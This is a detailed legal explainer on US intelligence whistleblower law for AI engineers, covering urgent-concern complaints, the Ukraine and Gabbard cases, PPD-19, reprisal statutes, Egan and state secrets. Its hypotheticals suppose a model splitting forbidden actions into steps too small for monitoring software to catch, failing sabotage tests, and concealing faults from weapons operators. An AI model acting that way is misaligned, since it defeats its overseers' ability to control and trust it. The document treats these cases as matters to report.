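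The words "problem" and "deficiency" are useful to an AI engineer because they can apply even when no one has broken a law, but the problem or deficiency must be "serious or flagrant", which rules out ordinary bugs.

Making a false statement to Congress about a material fact, or willfully withholding one from Congress, is also an urgent concern if the fact relates to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. So is reprisal, or a threat of it, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern through the procedure. In the copy of section 3033 in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the reprisal clause still cites a paragraph that Congress moved in 2024. Read literally, the clause now refers to the new rule on classified disclosures, but an inspector general would presumably read it as Congress intended.

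The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 widened the definition of an urgent concern. The problem previously had to involve classified information, and under section 3033 it also had to fall within the DNI's responsibility and authority. Congress removed both conditions, so an unclassified fault in an intelligence system can now qualify.

Section 416 still contains the old definition because Congress reenacted it in December 2022 using the text as it stood in October 2021, which left out the 2022 amendments. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy updated in September 2026, reprints the old definition, gives the changes in its notes and refers to a transitional clause on how they apply. DeVine treats the definition as substantively the same in all three statutes, which is surely what Congress intended. An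 engineer drafting a complaint could avoid the issue by meeting both definitions where possible.

### Three complaints about AI

Suppose an NSA system uses a model to sort intercepted messages, and an engineer finds from the logs that the model has been breaking forbidden actions into steps too small for the monitoring software to detect. This is a strong candidate for an urgent concern. The fault affects the operation of an intelligence activity and clearly bears on national security, and whether the model evaded the monitor is a question of fact. The engineer doesn't need to show that anyone intended the evasion.

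The complaint could still fail for lack of evidence. In 2026 the Intelligence Community Inspector General rejected one complaint partly because the complainant lacked firsthand knowledge of officials' intent and had no documents or witnesses to support the account. An engineer should therefore describe what the model did, when, and how to reproduce it, and leave out theories about why the model did it or what managers were hiding. The complaint would be weaker if the model had evaded monitoring only in the lab's own tests, before any agency used it, because the engineer would then have to connect the test to a real intelligence program.

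A false statement to Congress about test results fits the definition more easily. Suppose an agency official tells the House intelligence committee that a model passed every sabotage test, and the engineer knows it failed four of twenty. The number of failures is a material fact if it could influence the committee's view of the program. This part of the definition does not require a "serious or flagrant" problem or specify who must have made the statement, so it could arguably cover a company executive too. Only withholding must be "willful", so if the official had not mentioned the four failures, the engineer would need some evidence that the omission was deliberate. A false statement about the lab's commercial product would not count unless it bore on an intelligence activity.

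An engineer who thinks the agency should not deploy the model at all probably does not have an urgent concern, because the belief that no language model should help choose surveillance targets is a difference of opinion about policy, however well informed. The June 2022 version of DeVine's history noted that whistleblower protections did not extend to disagreements over policy or strategy unless there was a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality. The engineer would have a better case if officials had skipped a test that a binding directive required, or had falsely told Congress that the test took place.

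Many disputes about AI safety fall between these examples. For instance, officials may know that a model makes a dangerous error in one case out of fifty and decide that the benefits justify the risk. The engineer considers this a serious deficiency, while the officials consider it a policy judgment that is their job to make. An inspector general could reasonably agree with either, and the statute gives little guidance on how to decide.

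The 1998 Act gave whistleblowers a way to take complaints to Congress but, despite its name, did not protect them from reprisal, even when their complaints succeeded. That protection came later, chiefly from the presidential directive PPD-19 and 50 U.S.C. 3234.

### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 a member of the intelligence community filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Under the Act, Maguire had seven days to forward it to Congress.

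Maguire did not forward the complaint. As DeVine recounts, the White House Counsel's Office told him that much of it was covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. ODNI also asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal interpretations executive agencies normally follow, whether the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. On September 3 the office answered that it did not, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and his conversation with a foreign leader is not an intelligence activity. Under that opinion, Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint.

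This argument has some merit. The Act covers problems with intelligence activities, not everything an intelligence officer might learn at work, and Congress did not obviously mean to have the DNI's inspector general oversee presidential diplomacy. Atkinson disagreed, arguing that the complaint concerned one of the DNI's most important responsibilities. Nearly 70 inspectors general later protested that the opinion could discourage whistleblowers throughout the government. They objected partly to who was making the decision. If an agency head can ask the administration's own lawyers to overrule an inspector general, the seven-day duty applies only when those lawyers agree that the complaint meets the definition.

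Atkinson could not send Congress the complaint, but a separate provision required him to report unresolved differences with the DNI. He used it to tell the committees that the complaint existed. With the Act's procedure stalled, the committees received the text in late September, after public pressure and the opening of an impeachment inquiry.

Congress responded in the authorization act for fiscal 2022, which gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a matter is an urgent concern. An agency head can no longer lawfully withhold a complaint because other lawyers read the definition differently. But Congress kept the phrase "intelligence activity", so an inspector general who finds the 2019 reasoning persuasive can still apply it.

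ODNI renewed the argument over Atkinson's decision in 2026, when a House committee released transcripts from the case. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), ODNI accused him of relying on secondhand information and biased witnesses. That charge concerns credibility, whereas the 2019 opinion was about whether the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. The Act does not require firsthand knowledge, but a complaint based on it will be harder to dismiss.

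An inspector general can also use this sole authority to end a complaint. The Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven urgent-concern complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. The office judged three not urgent, found that two complainants had no standing, and still had one case open. The seventh complainant withdrew their intent to report to Congress, which stops the process.

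The inspector general rejected one of the three complaints because it concerned an individual employment grievance, which is a fair reading of the definition. In the other two, the inspector general relied heavily on missing corroboration, which sounds more like doubt about credibility. Under the office's flow chart, a complainant whose matter is urgent but not apparently credible may still go to the committees, while a finding of "not urgent" ends the process. If an inspector general finds a matter "not urgent" because of doubts about the evidence, the complainant therefore loses the direct route to the committees.

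DeVine reads the Act more broadly, concluding that Congress wanted people to be able to report wrongdoing securely whether or not an official called it urgent. The text gives that view some support, because direct contact with Congress depends on the inspector general not finding the complaint credible, and an inspector general who never considers its credibility has not found it credible. Still, an engineer would take a serious risk by acting on this reading against the inspector general's advice.

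### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, stalled at a later step. It alleged that somebody had restricted distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes.

Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), from the complainant's lawyers, gives the most detailed chronology. The complainant filed a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025, leaving out compartmented information because it was unclear who in the inspector general's office could see it. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, and the complainant completed the submission on May 21. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, determined that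 the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they appeared credible. Her office informed the complainant two days later, and the complainant gave notice that same day that they intended to contact the intelligence committees. The office asked ODNI for the necessary security direction.

On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson issued a second finding. She determined that the allegation about the intelligence report did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the one about the unreported crime. The lawyers say that nobody told their client about the second finding until February 2026, although the Act requires notice within three days of each action. The inspector general's office believed the new finding did not affect the complainant's right to go to Congress.

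*Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) cites a letter from Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, saying that the office's lawyer kept asking ODNI for the direction at least monthly. Fox took office in October and raised the matter with Gabbard on December 4. She said she had not known about it and promised guidance as soon as practicable. The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026. ODNI gave Fox guidance for transmitting the complaint the same day, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint*. He then had it hand-carried to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, who could read a redacted copy but not keep it.

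The two sides disagree about why this took eight months. Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October and the change of inspector general, according to Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. He called the intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. Gabbard denied hiding anything. In Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said that she had never possessed the complaint and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to give guidance.

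The complainant's lawyers accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that the law required the complaint to be sent to Congress within 21 days and called the delay an attempt to "bury" it. Gabbard replied, according to Reuters, that the 21-day limit applies only when an inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and apparently credible. Fox thought the matter was probably not urgent, but he accepted his predecessor's decision.

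Gabbard's position on the 21 days is defensible, since it matches the inspector general's flow chart, but it doesn't answer the other criticism. Once Johnson did not find the complaint credible, the complainant could use the direct route and needed only the DNI's guidance on how to do so securely. The shutdown and the arrival of a new inspector general cannot explain the silence from June to September. Fox's account places the delay in ODNI, where the acting general counsel received the requests and, according to Gabbard, never told her that the guidance was outstanding. The account does not establish that Gabbard blocked the guidance on purpose.

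After the Gang of Eight received the complaint, the complainant still wanted to brief the committees in person. ODNI's general counsel, Jack Dever, refused. He warned that the complainant might reveal secrets unlawfully and wrote that there might be "other means of appearing in front of Congress, but this is not it". He also said the complaint was classified because the complainant had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The complainant's lawyers replied that the form contained no compartmented information. On February 24, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote to Gabbard that the complainant still had no guidance and that ODNI had cited executive privilege in refusing to show the Gang of Eight the unredacted intelligence report (*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Gabbard left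 office in June, but the DNI's duties under the Act passed to her successor.

Eight months is a long delay for any complaint, and it could make one about AI useless. By the time the committees heard about a dangerous model, the agency might have replaced it twice or built other systems that depend on it.

### Who decides what Congress may hear

Both cases reflect a constitutional dispute that Congress and the executive have never settled. Presidents have long claimed authority to review and limit what classified information reaches Congress. The Senate passed a bill in 1998 to let intelligence staff take evidence of wrongdoing to Congress without their agency's approval, and the Justice Department called it unconstitutional. The resulting Act was a compromise, but President Clinton declared when he signed it that it did not limit his authority to control such disclosures.

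The executive's best argument rests on the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief and head of the executive branch. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that the president's power to control access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress. There is also a practical argument for strict secrecy, because the intelligence inspector general's mandate covers roughly 120,000 people, and one mistaken disclosure to a committee could expose a foreign source or a delicate negotiation. On this view, executive privilege belongs to the president, and a subordinate cannot waive it. Congress can still demand information from the agency and negotiate the terms, as the two branches usually do.

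Congress has a strong reply. It funds the intelligence agencies and writes the laws that govern them, and it cannot do either properly if the executive chooses which accusations against itself Congress may hear. In the 1998 Act, Congress found that it has a "need to know" about alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, deliberately using a term from the classification system. The intelligence committees already receive highly classified material and have secure rooms to discuss it in. *Egan* supports Congress's position as well as the president's, because the Court described judges as reluctant to intrude on the executive in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress arguably did so in this Act.

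On the statute alone, Congress has the stronger argument. The Act lets the agency head direct "how" an employee contacts the committees, but nothing in the text lets the agency head decide whether the contact happens or remove parts of the complaint. As Whistleblower Aid argued, the right means little if it lapses whenever an official declines to answer. Dever reasonably replied that the Act gives no deadline, a point the lawyers partly conceded. The constitutional question is closer, and a court might never reach it. The lawyers threatened to sue, but they would first have to show that the ban on judicial review of an "action taken" does not also cover a failure to act.

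The uncertainty favors the executive branch, which can keep waiting, while an engineer who takes the complaint to Congress without direction risks prosecution. A judge might find that a member of the intelligence committees was "entitled to receive" the information under the Espionage Act, but the engineer can't count on that. Section 798's exception for a committee's "lawful demand" is safer for the secrets that section covers, but the committee has to ask first. An engineer whose request for direction goes unanswered can still tell the committees that they filed a complaint and when. In November 2025, the Gabbard complainant's lawyers copied both committees on a letter that contained little more than that, more than two months before any member of Congress saw the complaint.

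## PPD-19 and the ban on reprisals in intelligence work

The 1998 Act did not ban reprisals, and a 2010 law banned them only in general terms, for complaints to the new Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The first detailed ban was the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), a presidential directive usually called PPD-19. Aftergood's *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (2012) reports that Obama acted because Congress kept failing to extend the main federal whistleblower law to intelligence staff. Congress has since turned most of the directive into statute and, in 2018, extended the ban to contractors' employees. An engineer on an NSA contract now has a legal right not to suffer reprisal, but can almost never enforce it in court.

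### The directive part by part

Part A of PPD-19 bars officials from taking or threatening a personnel action against "any employee serving in an Intelligence Community Element" as punishment for a protected disclosure. Such actions include dismissal, demotion, a bad evaluation and an order to undergo psychiatric testing. An employee who suspects reprisal can ask the agency's inspector general to review the case. The inspector general may recommend reinstatement, back pay or damages. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may reject it.

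Part B forbids reprisals that affect a person's eligibility for access to classified information. It binds officials throughout the executive branch, so it applies to an ordinary Army command as well as the NSA. The review works the same way, except that the inspector general may also recommend that the agency reconsider the clearance.

Part C lets an employee who has exhausted the agency's own review ask for an external one. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene a panel, chairs it, and picks two other inspectors general, neither from the agency that first handled the case. The panel has 180 days to finish its review. It too can only recommend corrective action, and the agency head has 90 days to report what action was taken in response.

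PPD-19 protects reports to supervisors in the direct chain of command, the agency head, the relevant inspectors general and the Director of National Intelligence. It protects a report to Congress only if the employee followed the urgent-concern procedure. It does not protect disclosures to the press. Under its last part, the directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### Does it cover contractors, and is it still in force?

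PPD-19 does not define "employee" or mention intelligence contractors. POGO, a watchdog group that had pressed for the directive's release, complained in *Does New Policy Protect Intelligence Whistleblowers* that the administration had not clarified whether the directive covered contractors. Perry (2014) concluded in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, a Congressional Research Service report, that it apparently did not.

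This is probably right for Part A. A lab engineer stationed at the NSA could argue that they are "serving in" the agency, but the remedies assume a government job that the agency can restore. DeVine notes that the intelligence community's implementing rules, Intelligence Community Directive 120, exclude contractors from the protection against personnel actions.

Part B, by contrast, seems to cover contractors as well as government staff, because it defines eligibility for access partly by reference to a 1960 executive order on safeguarding classified information in private industry. Directive 120 applies the clearance protection to contractors, and *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a page on the inspectors general's shared website, also describes them as covered. But the page's list of permitted recipients for contractors includes any member of Congress,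 the Government Accountability Office and a court, none of which appears in PPD-19's own list. An engineer who relied on the page could make a report that PPD-19 does not protect.

PPD-19 has no expiry date, and official guidance for whistleblowers still treats it as current. But any president can revoke or rewrite it, as Perry pointed out, and the public might not learn of the change at once. According to POGO, the directive was not officially public for several months. Revocation would leave the later statutes in place but remove part of the procedures for enforcing them, because Congress left much of those procedures to the president.

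### Section 3234: jobs

Congress first wrote the ban on personnel reprisals into law in 2014, but only for government employees. A year earlier, Edward Snowden had claimed that the official channels did not protect a contractor like him. He was largely right about reprisal by an employer in intelligence work, and Congress did not extend the ban to contractors' employees until January 2018.

The current text is in 50 U.S.C. 3234, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It names six agencies: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and ODNI. It also covers any other agency or unit, except the FBI, that the president has determined to be chiefly engaged in foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This coverage is narrower than the full intelligence community. An engineer whose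 customer is a military intelligence unit would have to find out whether a president has made that determination about the unit.

The law protects employees of these agencies' contractors and subcontractors, so it can cover employees of a lab that serves the NSA through a cloud company. The definition does not require the employee to hold a clearance or work on the intelligence contract.

A contractor's employee may report to:

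- the Director of National Intelligence, or someone the director has designated
- the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, or the appropriate inspector general of the agency concerned
- a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command
- a supervisor at the agency or the company who is responsible for the subject, up to the head of either
- a congressional intelligence committee, or one of its members

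The list of protected recipients omits the Armed Services committees, the company's board and outside AI safety organizations. ODNI's *Selected Excerpts* reproduces the 2018 version, which protected contractors' employees only when they reported to the government or the intelligence committees. An engineer who first raised a problem with their own manager, as most people would, had no protection. Congress added protection for reports to the company's managers in two steps in 2022. It also banned threats of reprisal and extended the prohibition to agency officials who punish a contractor's employee.

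The report must concern something the employee "reasonably believes" to be evidence of abuse of authority, mismanagement, a breach of federal law or regulations, gross waste of government money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. When courts apply the same wording about danger to ordinary federal employees, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A model that conceals faults from the operators of a weapons system could well qualify. A general fear that advanced AI will escape human control probably isn't specific enough. "Mismanagement" may be more useful to an AI engineer because it doesn't require any danger. In 2022 Congress also dropped the requirement that mismanagement be "gross" when a contractor's employee reports it.

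Under another 2022 amendment, a report keeps its protection even if the employee made it in the normal course of their duties. This matters particularly to safety staff, since a lab cannot argue that a red-teamer's report of a dangerous result is unprotected because writing it was part of the job.

The section protects only "lawful" disclosures but never defines the word. The lab's chief executive is on the list of recipients, but giving classified test results to a chief executive who has no clearance is a crime, and the statute does not protect it. The same applies to a member of an intelligence committee. Congress added that nothing in the section authorizes punishing someone who "lawfully discloses information to Congress", but it did not specify what makes a classified disclosure lawful when the person has not followed the urgent-concern procedure. That procedure can stall for months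 while a complainant waits for security directions, as it did in the Gabbard case. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposal to require inspectors general to give those directions within seven days.

Section 3234 binds a private employer's managers. It applies to any employee "of an agency or of a contractor" who has authority over personnel actions, including reassignment and any significant change in duties. Moving the engineer to another project can therefore be an illegal reprisal even if their salary stays the same. A manager is not excused because an NSA official asked for the move, unless the official issued a mandatory order and had the authority to do so. This exception may matter a good deal in practice, because an agency can often insist that a contractor remove someone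 from a classified program. An official who gives such an order in reprisal still breaks the law, even though the lab manager who follows it does not.

### Section 3341(j): clearances

A separate provision, 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), forbids retaliation through a person's security clearance or access to classified information. It covers all executive agencies, so it also protects an engineer whose lab works only for ordinary military commands. Since 2018 it has covered contractors' employees, treating the contracting agency as their employer.

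Section 3341(j) binds only agency personnel, however. Federal security rules require a lab to report adverse information about its cleared staff, and such a report can lead the government to revoke a clearance. The section does not prohibit a lab manager from filing such a report out of spite.

Its list of recipients also differs slightly, naming the government agency's head and responsible supervisors but not the company's, although a supervisor in the engineer's direct chain of command may count. A lawful report to an agency's inspector general is safer because both sections list it.

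An employee may appeal within the agency up to 90 days after notice of the decision. If the disclosure contributed to the decision, the agency must find a violation unless it shows that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the disclosure. In weighing that defense, the agency gives "the utmost deference" to its own assessment of the threat to national security. An ordinary federal agency accused of reprisal must meet the tougher standard of clear and convincing evidence.

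If the employee wins, the agency must take corrective action, which can include back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. A 2025 Senate bill would have removed that cap, according to PolicyRisk. The intelligence legislation passed that December, as part of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has no section devoted to whistleblowers, and the cap appears to remain.

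The biggest gap in protection is that an employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year if the agency imposed it to investigate them. The agency can extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. Government employees may, where practicable, keep their employment status during an appeal, but this does not help lab engineers because they are not government employees.

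Gilchrist (2017), a law review article on clearance decisions, describes a hypothetical scientist who is qualified only for jobs that need a clearance. Most AI engineers have more options, since many commercial jobs in the industry don't require one, but losing a clearance would still end their access to the system they were worried about.

### One claim from complaint to remedy

Suppose the engineer lawfully reports to the NSA's inspector general that a model is evading the agency's monitoring software. The engineer's manager at the lab, unhappy about trouble with an important customer, moves them to a commercial product and fires them two months later. Meanwhile, the NSA suspends the engineer's clearance and opens an investigation.

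The engineer now has two claims. The claim about the job falls under section 3234 and goes to the inspector general of the NSA or of the intelligence community. The investigator would want to know who at the lab knew about the report, when they learned of it, and how the lab treated other people with similar performance. Unclassified emails and old evaluations could be enough to answer those questions.

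The procedure is less clear. Section 3234 sets no deadline for the investigation and specifies no remedy. It directs the president to provide for enforcement, as far as possible, in the way the government handles reprisals against ordinary federal employees. But the personnel protections in PPD-19 and Directive 120 don't cover contractors, and the version of Directive 120 that DeVine described in 2024 dated from 2016, two years before Congress extended the ban to them. An inspector general can still investigate. If the finding favors the engineer, it goes to the NSA, which never employed them and cannot give them their job back. The NSA could press the lab to act, and the lab might agree in order to keep a large customer, but nothing in the section lets the agency order the lab to rehire the engineer or pay them.

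The procedure for the clearance claim is clearer but slower. The engineer may have to wait through a year's suspension. If the NSA revokes the clearance, the engineer can appeal within the agency, where an inspector general has 180 days, or longer in some cases, to establish the facts. If that appeal fails, the engineer has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

Whistleblowers can also ask for an external review panel. Congress wrote these panels into law in 2019 (50 U.S.C. § 3236), but the inspector general of the intelligence community still decides whether to convene one. The panel now has 270 days instead of 180, and the agency head then has 90 days to consider its recommendation and reply. For employees, the panel may recommend reinstatement or reconsideration of their clearance. "In any other case", which may be where a contractor's employee fits, it may recommend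 whatever it thinks appropriate. If the agency ignores the panel, the director of national intelligence tells the president.

A year's suspension, the fact-finding, the panel and the reply together take about two and a half years, not counting the time for the parties to file and the agency to decide. Perry's 2014 criticisms of PPD-19 still apply to much of this process. The first review takes place inside the accused agency, and the agency head can disregard the external panel.

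The engineer on the NSA contract has no right under section 3234 to bring the lab before a judge or jury, and no one in the process can issue an order that binds the lab. By contrast, an employee fired by a publicly traded company for reporting securities fraud can complain to the Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the department can order the company to reinstate them. If the department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An ordinary federal employee can take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, and then to a federal appeals court.

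The engineer might still sue under another law. California, for instance, lets employees sue if they are fired for reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. Two doctrines can end such a suit before a court decides whether the lab retaliated.

### *Egan* and clearance decisions

Thomas Egan worked at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then fired him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court called the decision to grant a clearance "a sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call" that belongs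 to the executive branch.

The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise. Congress banned retaliatory clearance decisions in section 3341(j), but added that nothing in the section permits judicial review of agency actions under it, or a private suit over the merits of a clearance decision.

*Egan* concerned a government employer, but some courts have applied it to private ones. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes the case closest to a lab engineer's situation. Dana Johnson, an engineer at the defense company Raytheon, worked on a special access program for the Navy and told supervisors he believed the company was defrauding its customer. He alleged that Raytheon retaliated by reporting him to the Navy for suspected security violations. The Navy investigated and revoked his clearance, and Raytheon fired him. Johnson sued under the False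 Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that it had no jurisdiction, because it could not judge whether Raytheon's reasons were a pretext without also judging the Navy's reasons.

Judge Higginson, dissenting, warned that the ruling would "essentially immunize government contractors from any liability" whenever an employee had lost a clearance. On Johnson's account, the company started the investigation that led to the loss of his clearance, then relied on the result as its defense. A lab could do the same to an engineer, and making a more serious security allegation might strengthen its legal position.

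The rule varies by federal circuit. The Johnson decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. California, where several leading labs are based, is in the Ninth Circuit, which let a discrimination suit against Raytheon proceed in *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011). The plaintiff argued that Raytheon had used the denial of his clearance as an excuse to fire him, but he did not challenge the denial itself. He had evidence that the company kept other engineers who had lost their clearances. A lab engineer could try the same argument, especially at a company where most engineering jobs need no clearance. The law is less favorable in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The federal appeals court there has held that *Egan* also shields the decision to open a clearance investigation, although that case involved a federal employee.

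Courts still disagree about whether *Egan* is a jurisdictional bar. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April the Seventh Circuit ruled against the worker but called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", which would normally mean that a defendant can lose the defense by failing to raise it.

If the lab fired the engineer but their clearance is intact, *Egan* should not matter much, because a court can examine the company's motives without reviewing the government's clearance decision.

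### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security, even when the information would decide the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a military plane testing secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians aboard sued. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, the evidence is excluded, however badly the other side needs it.

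Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it can intervene in a suit between private parties to do so. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that they accused of helping the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit ruled 6–5 that the whole case had to be dismissed. The majority thought that even if the men could make their case without secrets, the company could not defend itself without risking the exposure of secrets.

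An engineer's suit could fail in the same way. The engineer may need classified logs to show that the report about the model was reasonable. The lab may respond that the engineer mishandled the classified project, and need that project's records to prove it. The government can withhold either. A judge should let the case continue if unclassified evidence is enough, such as an email in which a manager admits a retaliatory motive, but must dismiss it if a fair trial would put secrets at risk. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), an appeals court dismissed a CIA officer's racial discrimination suit because the evidence about his and his colleagues' work was secret.

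### Should these disputes stay out of court?

The government's case against allowing reprisal lawsuits is strongest for security clearances. Officials deciding whether to grant a clearance must predict whether a person will keep secrets, often from small warning signs that would not prove misconduct in court. The executive branch resolves doubts against the applicant because one wrong prediction can do enormous damage. If every revocation after a complaint led to a lawsuit, an employee under suspicion could file a complaint to protect their access, and officials might hesitate to remove someone dangerous.

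Trials also create risks, because the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and even a small factual dispute can reveal what an agency is working on. A plaintiff could use the threat of exposure to extract a settlement. On this view, an inspector general, who already has access to the program, is a better judge than a court.

Critics reply that deciding whether an official took away a clearance in revenge is different from deciding whether the person deserves one. Judges routinely decide questions of motive. They also handle classified evidence in criminal trials, under a 1980 law that lets prosecutors substitute unclassified summaries if the defendant can still get a fair trial. The government does not always judge secrecy well in its own cases. When the accident report in *Reynolds* became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed nothing about the secret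 equipment.

The critics have the stronger argument when a private company fires someone whose clearance is intact. The judge would not have to review a security decision, and the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege if sensitive evidence came up. *Egan* does not stop Congress from giving that person a right to sue the company, but Congress did not include one in section 3234.

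## The defense contractor laws and their intelligence gap

Most other employees of government contractors can already sue an employer that punishes them for making a report, a right that section 3234 doesn't provide. This right comes from 10 U.S.C. 4701, which covers companies that work for the Pentagon or NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712, which covers companies that work for other federal agencies, such as the Energy Department. Both laws exclude intelligence work, so an engineer whose lab serves the NSA can't use either one, though an engineer whose lab serves an ordinary Army command can use the first. In May 2026 the Senate voted to remove the exclusion, but the House had not agreed by the end of November.

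### Who and what the laws protect

Under section 4701, a contractor may not fire, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for a protected disclosure. The law also covers subcontractors, which matters because a lab may supply its model through a cloud company that holds the main contract. The employee does not need a security clearance to be protected.

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, gross waste of the department's money, abuse of authority relating to a contract, a violation of law related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who knows that a lab billed the Army for safety tests it never ran has evidence of a violation of law. If the lab ran the tests badly, the engineer would have to show that the mismanagement was gross, which Section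 3234 does not require of an intelligence contractor's employee.

Danger to the public is the only subject on the list with no stated link to a contract. Read literally, the law protects an employee of any lab with a Pentagon contract who tells an inspector general that the lab's commercial model is about to cause serious harm, even if nobody in the military uses that model. A lab would probably argue that Congress was writing about contracts and meant only dangers connected with them. The text better supports the literal reading, but an engineer who relied on it would be taking a risk.

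The employee may report to:

- a member of Congress, or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress
- a Pentagon or NASA employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

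This list is longer than section 3234's and includes the Armed Services committees. But it is narrower in one respect, because a supervisor in the engineer's direct chain of command counts only if they have some responsibility for dealing with misconduct, which the head of a research team might not have. An engineer who raises a problem with the team is therefore safer if they also send it to the lab's compliance office.

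Section 4712 works nearly the same way for other agencies. It would apply, for instance, to an engineer who tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons under an Energy Department contract, unless the customer is the department's intelligence office.

### No permission to release secrets

Neither law authorizes anyone to receive classified information. Section 4712 ends with a rule that it creates no right to disclose classified information "not otherwise provided by law". Congress enacted the same rule for defense contractors in section 827(h) of the defense policy law for fiscal 2013. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules, repeats the section 4712 rule at FAR 3.902. The quoted words preserve rights that exist under other laws, so an engineer may still give classified evidence to a cleared investigator who needs it.

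The list of recipients can mislead readers who don't know this rule. It includes any member of Congress, but the aide who opens the member's mail may have no clearance, and a courthouse clerk almost certainly has none. Sending classified test results to either could be a crime.

The law is less clear on whether the lab could then fire the engineer. Section 3234 protects only "lawful" disclosures, but section 4701 doesn't contain that word. The engineer could argue that the member of Congress is on the list, so the ban on reprisal applies even though the disclosure was illegal. The lab would answer that it would have fired anyone who mishandled secrets, and it would probably win, because its contract obliges it to guard the information. The engineer would do better to give the member's office an unclassified account of the problem and offer the details to cleared staff in a secure room.

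### From complaint to court

An engineer who suffers a reprisal while working under a Pentagon contract has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to describe a violation, or has already gone through another proceeding. The investigation can take 180 days, plus up to 180 more if the engineer agrees. The inspector general then sends a report to the engineer, the company and the head of the agency. The agency head has 30 days to decide.

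The agency head can issue an order that binds the lab, which the NSA cannot do in a section 3234 case. The order can require the lab to reinstate the engineer and to cover the engineer's back pay, other damages and legal costs. If the lab refuses, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce the order. The lab can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

If the agency head denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint (longer if an extension was agreed), the engineer then has two years to sue the lab in federal district court. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury.

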